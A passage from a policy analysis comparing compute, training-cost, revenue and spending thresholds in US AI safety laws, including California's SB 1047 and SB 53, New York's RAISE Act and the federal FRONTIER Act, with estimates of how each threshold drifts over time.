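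Computing costs more than the CNAS trend predicted, at least for developers who rent. On that trend, 10^26 operations should have cost about $80 million by 2026, but they cost $165 million on H100s at the March 2026 contract rent. Even if rents never fell, matching the 2024 model in 2028 would cost about $3 million if methods improved at the CNAS rate. At the slowest rate of progress in Tadepalli's range, it would cost about $29 million, still well under a $100 million line.

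The prices customers pay to use models offer a less direct check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated what it cost to run several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models offering the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. At that pace, a $155 million cost would fall to between about $16,000 and $250,000 in four years.

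Training costs have probably not fallen as fast as usage prices. Part of the drop in prices came from competition between sellers. A developer can also spend more on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run, which lowers the usage price but raises the training cost. To isolate the gain from better methods, the price study covered only models that anyone can download and run, where profit margins are thin, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, slightly more than CNAS assumed. On a test of graduate-level science, usage prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

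Direct evidence on training costs is scarce. CNAS expected matching GPT-4 to cost $4 million in 2024. DeepSeek's V3, which beat the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks that December, had a final training run valued at $5.6 million. Nobody is known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2024, so the starting point of the $1 million forecast cannot be checked against a real model.

### The burden on smaller developers

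The simplest argument for a dollar line is that it spares smaller companies, which falling prices would eventually bring over a fixed operations line. On the CNAS hardware trend, however, a run of 10^26 operations still costs tens of millions of dollars throughout the 2020s and about $6 million in 2034, so university groups and most start-ups would stay under a 10^26 line for years even without a dollar test. By the rough estimate based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, a dollar line would exempt about 21 of the 81 models expected to pass 10^26 by the end of 2028. Most of the exempted developers would be companies spending between about $30 million and $100 million on a run.

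A law can also lighten the burden without exempting anyone completely. *Certified Safe* suggests several thresholds, with a simple duty to report at the lowest and full certification at the highest. Heim and Koessler would similarly use test results to determine which safeguards a developer has to keep.

### Whether a trailing model is a safe one

Mowshowitz disliked the dollar test in SB 1047 but offered the best defence of its practical effect. He argued that by the time a developer trains whatever $100 million buys in 2026, someone else will already have trained a bigger model. At the time, the bill let a developer avoid most duties by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability. A model well behind the leaders would usually qualify, so leaving it out of the law would spare its developer only some paperwork.

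Research by Mertens and colleagues gives this argument some support. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used to train them. A developer with a much smaller budget is therefore unlikely to be the first to reach a new level of ability, so a law that covers the biggest spenders will usually cover the first model to reach that level.

How much warning this gives depends on how long an uncovered developer takes to catch up. Suppose a covered model turns out to have a dangerous ability. The table shows how long a model just under the threshold would take to match it, if computing per dollar grows by 45% a year and every developer has equally good methods.

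| Size of the covered model's run | Yearly gain from methods | Warning with an operations line | Warning with a dollar line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the line | 2.5-fold | 21 months | 15 months |
| 5 times the line | 6-fold | 11 months | 9 months |
| 25 times the line | 2.5-fold | 42 months | 30 months |
| 25 times the line | 6-fold | 22 months | 18 months |

Grok 4, at about five times either threshold, corresponds to the top two rows. Cheaper hardware shortens the warning by two months to a year. If rental prices stay flat, the two kinds of line give the same warning.

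The warning would be longer if better methods help large developers most, as the experiments with small models suggest, and shorter if the uncovered developer can learn from the larger model's output. Past releases suggest it would be short. According to CNAS, an open equivalent of GPT-3 appeared after 14 months and one of GPT-3.5 after seven.

Mowshowitz's argument works well if tests show that the larger model is harmless, because a smaller model with the same abilities is probably harmless too. If tests show that the larger model can help someone build a biological weapon, its developer has legal duties to guard against that. But a year or two later, another company can release a model with the same ability and have no duties under the law, and the earlier warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The exemption in the June text would have handled this case better than the dollar threshold,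 because it depended on showing that a model was not hazardous, and a model matching a known dangerous one could hardly qualify.

Safeguards also don't pass from one developer to another. A large company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and protect the weights from theft. A smaller company may lack the staff to do the same, or may publish its weights, after which nobody can withdraw every copy. CNAS expects open releases to become more likely as training gets cheaper, because more organisations will be both able to afford a given level of ability and willing to give it away.

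Delay has some value because society can use the time to prepare. Software companies can fix the weaknesses a model finds, and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If defences improve quickly enough, the threshold could stay where it is or rise.

### Small and specialised models

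Governor Newsom warned in his veto message that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The clearest example is biology, where the 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Renting H100s for that much computing cost about $165,000 at March 2026 prices. No plausible change in chip prices would bring the cost of training such a model near a $100 million threshold.

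The bill's sponsors aimed it at a few companies with very large training budgets. That addresses the complaint that it would burden small firms, but not Newsom's point that small models can be dangerous.

The similar-performance clause that Wiener deleted in June 2024 came closer to addressing that point, because it applied no matter how little computing a model used. But it would probably still have missed a specialised biology model, since it compared models on general benchmarks.

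A better reply, from Heim and Koessler, is that a training threshold should be only one part of AI law. They recommend that most requirements not depend on training compute, and that other rules deal with risky uses of smaller systems. Such rules, which SB 1047 did not contain, would reduce the danger of the false sense of security that Newsom feared. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a separate threshold makes sense for biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less computing than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers, and the quality of the data may matter more than the quantity of computing.

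### What each side must believe

If a particular ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, is dangerous whenever it appears and whoever has it, an operations line is better than a dollar line, but neither is satisfactory if it stays fixed. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, an operations line has to fall by 60% a year to keep covering the same ability, from 10^26 to about 6 × 10^24 after three years. If computing per dollar also grows by 45% a year, a dollar line has to fall by about 72% a year, from $100 million to about $2 million over the same three years. Lines that low would cover many more developers, including some that could barely afford to comply.

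If the main danger lies in abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should stay close to the largest training runs and rise as they grow. The amount of computing that a dollar threshold buys rises too slowly for this, because spending on the largest runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

A fixed $100 million threshold is the right choice on grounds of danger only if society's ability to cope with more capable models grows about as fast as the capability that sum can buy. Under the pooled estimate and the 45% hardware trend, society would have to absorb a 3.6-fold rise in effective compute every year. If rents are flat, the yearly rise is 2.5-fold, the same as under a threshold set in operations. Supporters who doubt that society can adapt that quickly can still defend the dollar threshold, but they have to argue that exempting developers below it is worth the added risk.

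CNAS points out that the 2023 executive order set its 10^26-operation threshold because the capabilities of larger models were unknown, not because models of that size were known to be dangerous. It expected regulators to learn from companies' reports, then lower the threshold if models of that size proved dangerous or raise it if they did not. SB 1047 would have let California's agency adjust the bill's operations threshold in this way, but not its dollar threshold.

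## Why have lawmakers turned to revenue and total spending instead?

Revenue tests spare small companies without requiring anyone to estimate what a training run would have cost at market prices. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that define a frontier model solely by a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would add a test based on a company's spending on AI development. The effect of these dollar thresholds also changes over time, because revenue and budgets at the leading AI companies have been growing several-fold a year.

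### California's second attempt

Senator Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that mostly requires developers to disclose how they handle risk. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the bill had a threshold of 10^26 operations but, unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, no dollar threshold. The bill was meant to implement the report by Bommasani and colleagues, whose doubts about training cost may explain the omission.

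At that stage, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, lists what the attorney general would have had to consider, including whether developers could tell before training that the law applied to them, how complex the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A training-cost test is complex and hard for outsiders to verify, whereas companies already calculate last year's revenue for their accounts, and listed companies publish it.

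The committee added a revenue test in July, at $100 million a year, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By the September hearing the figure was $500 million. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the increase as one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change the definition. The $500 million figure therefore looks more like the result of negotiation than an estimate of where danger begins. Newsom approved the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

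Developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have some duties if they train a frontier model, as Wiener stressed to fellow legislators at a hearing (transcript published by CalMatters). They must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, covering such things as its languages and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. But most of the obligations fall only on the larger companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Those companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

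The exact threshold therefore matters less than it did under SB 1047, where a developer had no duties for a model deemed to cost $99 million.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's. When she signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The March 2026 amendment borrows California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. No developer had to apply New York's original cost test, so its removal is not evidence that the test would have failed in practice.

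Matching definitions help keep state laws consistent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that states could answer technical questions about training differently, so that one state's law covers a model and another's does not. Cost tests would have added disagreements about price.

The New York State Senate text also settles some questions that the cost test left open. Computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10^26 operations. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model with 10^24 operations therefore has no duties, and the law needs no separate dollar threshold like SB 1047's $10 million to protect them.

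However, the original act's rule on distillation no longer applies, so a distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

### What revenue misses

The $500 million test counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, including revenue that doesn't come from AI, as *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post, points out. Google and Meta would meet it with advertising revenue alone. A bank that trained one frontier model would also be a large developer, even if few people used the model.

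By contrast, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model using several times 10^26 operations and remain below the revenue threshold, because investment is not revenue. Developers that give their models away may also stay below it, since millions of people can use an open-weight model while its developer earns little.

State backing also complicates how New York's law applies. The law does not define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether government grants count. Its definition of a "person" covers companies, but covers other organisations only if they are nongovernmental. A state-owned company could therefore be a frontier developer, but the government that owns it would not seem to be an affiliate. A laboratory run directly by a government would apparently fall outside the law.

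The test also lags a company's growth because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that earns $150 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028 has only the lighter duties until January 2029, even if its model becomes one of the most widely used in the world during 2028.

Revenue has some connection to risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, because a single flaw could disrupt the many businesses and agencies that depend on the system. A company with high AI revenue probably has many such customers. It can also afford lawyers and safety staff. The connection between revenue and risk is much weaker for a model that its developer has not released.

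### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using a developer's spending to decide whether a law covers it. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It has no revenue condition, so a company with no sales could be covered.

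Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the properties of a single model are the right thing to measure. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that worked through problems at length before answering and beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the team is less dangerous than one large model just because each member took less computing to train.

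Future methods could make training compute harder to define. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, legislatures must decide whether that use counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the new model is not covered even though it depends on the old one.

Some risks come from the company as a whole. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. Risks can also come from combining two models, such as a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Rules that apply only to models above a threshold would miss many of these risks.

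Ball and Ramakrishnan cite finance as a precedent. US regulators approve each drug separately because a drug changes little once it leaves the factory, but they supervise many financial firms as institutions because a bank's failings can suddenly make a sound product risky. AI products also change quickly. A law aimed at companies could require regular reports on any dangerous abilities found, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

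Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. The second objection, which they find more worrying, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the leaders. They reply that the leading companies would still need special oversight, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

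The state laws adopt only part of the proposal. They apply a company-size test only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that spends billions on smaller, more efficient models is not covered, so the laws keep one of the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and divides the developers above it into tiers:

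| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a risk framework, register, and have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

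Both sums include affiliates, and a developer's tier can change on the first day of any month. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, explained the choice of test in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that tying coverage to substantial research investment would limit the bill to a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

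The two kinds of law can classify the same developer differently. The companies in this table are invented, and each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $0 | $3 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
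| Young AI company | $200 million | $250 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Large |
| Bank with one frontier model | $20 billion | $60 billion | $400 million | Heaviest duties | Lowest tier |
| Fast-growing AI company | $3 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | Heaviest duties | Large |
| Market leader | $10 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | Heaviest duties | Very large |

The laboratory spends twice as much as the young AI company but has fewer federal duties because it has no revenue. The $50 million floor is low enough that most companies with a popular product would exceed it, but it excludes developers with high spending and little or no revenue, which a spending test should cover better than a revenue test.

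If the bill passed, states could not impose their own duties on frontier developers for risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so companies would not have to apply both systems. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is meant to displace. The bank in the table would then no longer have its heaviest duties.

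### Money paid instead of market prices

The federal bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, instead of valuing computing at market rental prices. A company that rents H100s at $1.70 an hour counts $1.70, even if the market price has risen to $2.35. Spending on staff and failed experiments also counts, so nobody has to decide where the final training run began.

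A new difficulty is deciding what a payment was for, because developers use the same data centres for research and for serving customers, which is not on the bill's list. The definition doesn't say how to divide the cost, so a company close to the $1 billion threshold could divide it in its own favour, much as a company close to the $100 million threshold could have chosen a favourable rent.

The bill also ignores whether a company's accounts treat a payment as an immediate expense or spread it over several years. If a developer pays $800 million for a training cluster, the amount Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's hardware, the whole sum could count at once. Thirty-six months later the payment drops out of the total, although the chips may still be running. A developer renting the same computing would build up the cost gradually.

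Dean Ball has written a draft statute that relies on US accounting rules and counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. A data centre used mainly to serve customers would presumably not count.

Ball's draft also treats two companies as affiliates if one controls at least 25% of the other's votes. The FRONTIER Act sets no percentage, and its definition seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers only control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that the developer owns directly would not be an affiliate. New York's text covers both direct and indirect control. Unless Congress corrects the wording, a developer could try the manoeuvre that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the law to prevent.

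### Thresholds that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the federal thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. Each threshold should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. But the bill would allow the official only to raise the thresholds.

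This conflicts with one of the listed factors, since better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. At Tadepalli's pooled rate of progress, a model that needs 10^26 operations at one review would need only 1.6 × 10^25 at the next. Congress would have to change the law if the official concluded that such models were dangerous, and probably also if an earlier increase turned out to be a mistake.

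Other laws divide this power differently:

| Law | Who reviews the thresholds | How often | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | As needed | Amend them |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, from 2027 | Recommend changes to the legislature |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly, from 2028 | Recommend changes to the governor and legislature |
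| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | At least every two years | Raise them |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the Californian recommendations cover the definitions of both a frontier model and a large developer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, fears that legal definitions will drift further apart as each jurisdiction updates its own. It wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would be closer to the aim of these laws but would need tests that experts agree on.

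The federal reviews also depend on an office that does not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's other tasks, including licensing the assessment organisations, writing rules and handling reports of safety incidents. An overstretched office could easily leave the thresholds unchanged.

The bill's progress was slow. In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was still pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-September, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced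 an appeal for faster action on AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

### How fast the new sums drift

A fixed $500 million is already small beside the leading companies. Growth in early 2026 took Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, from 18 times the threshold to more than 50 times in about a quarter. (The laws use actual revenue for the preceding calendar year, which is lower for a company growing this fast.)

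Revenue growth mainly affects which smaller companies cross the threshold, because the leading developers would have the heavier duties even if it were much higher. If revenue triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it has at the leading developers, a company with $50 million in sales passes the $500 million threshold in about 25 months. If revenue doubles every year, that takes about 40 months. After three years of tripling, the threshold would have to rise to $13.5 billion to stay at the same fraction of a leader's revenue.

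Inflation also moves companies toward the revenue threshold, though far more slowly. A company with $400 million in sales that grows only at the rate of inflation, at 3% a year, would cross it after about seven and a half years. An inflation clause would therefore make more sense for a revenue test than for a training-cost test, but New York's definition has none.

A developer that cuts its prices can gain many more users while staying below a revenue threshold and avoiding the heavier duties. Zhu estimated that prices for AI services were falling by 40% or 7% a year, depending on the method. If that continues for three years, a company with revenue just under $500 million could sell 4.6 times as much service for the same revenue at the 40% rate, or 1.2 times as much at the 7% rate.

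Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. They are probably right about which companies lead, but by Epoch AI's estimates the computing budgets of Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing threefold or fourfold a year. A company's position under the FRONTIER Act also depends on its growth, because the bill adds up three years of spending:

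36-month total = latest year's spending × (1 + 1/r + 1/r²)

Here r is the factor by which spending grows each year. The table shows how much a company must spend in the latest year to reach each tier.

| Yearly growth in spending | Latest year's spending to reach $1 billion | Latest year's spending to reach $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| Twofold | $571 million | $5.7 billion |
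| Threefold | $692 million | $6.9 billion |

The lower federal tier is therefore easier to reach than Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in a single year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so it has very likely passed the spending test for the top tier. Z.ai disclosed spending $216 million on research computing. If that spending doubles annually, its 36-month total would reach $1 billion about 17 months later, and sooner once staff are included. The company would still need a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue to count as large.

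If a company's 36-month total is $1.1 billion and triples each year, it reaches $10 billion in two years. The company could move from the bottom of the large tier to the spending level of the top tier between one federal review and the next.

When chips get cheaper, a developer's total spending does not fall if it uses the savings to buy more computing, as the leading companies have done. But a company spending just under $1 billion can do more research without crossing the threshold, so falling prices loosen a spending test to some extent, as they do a training-cost test. A chip shortage has the reverse effect on developers that rent chips, because the same experiments cost more and bring them closer to the threshold. It would have little effect on developers that already own their chips.
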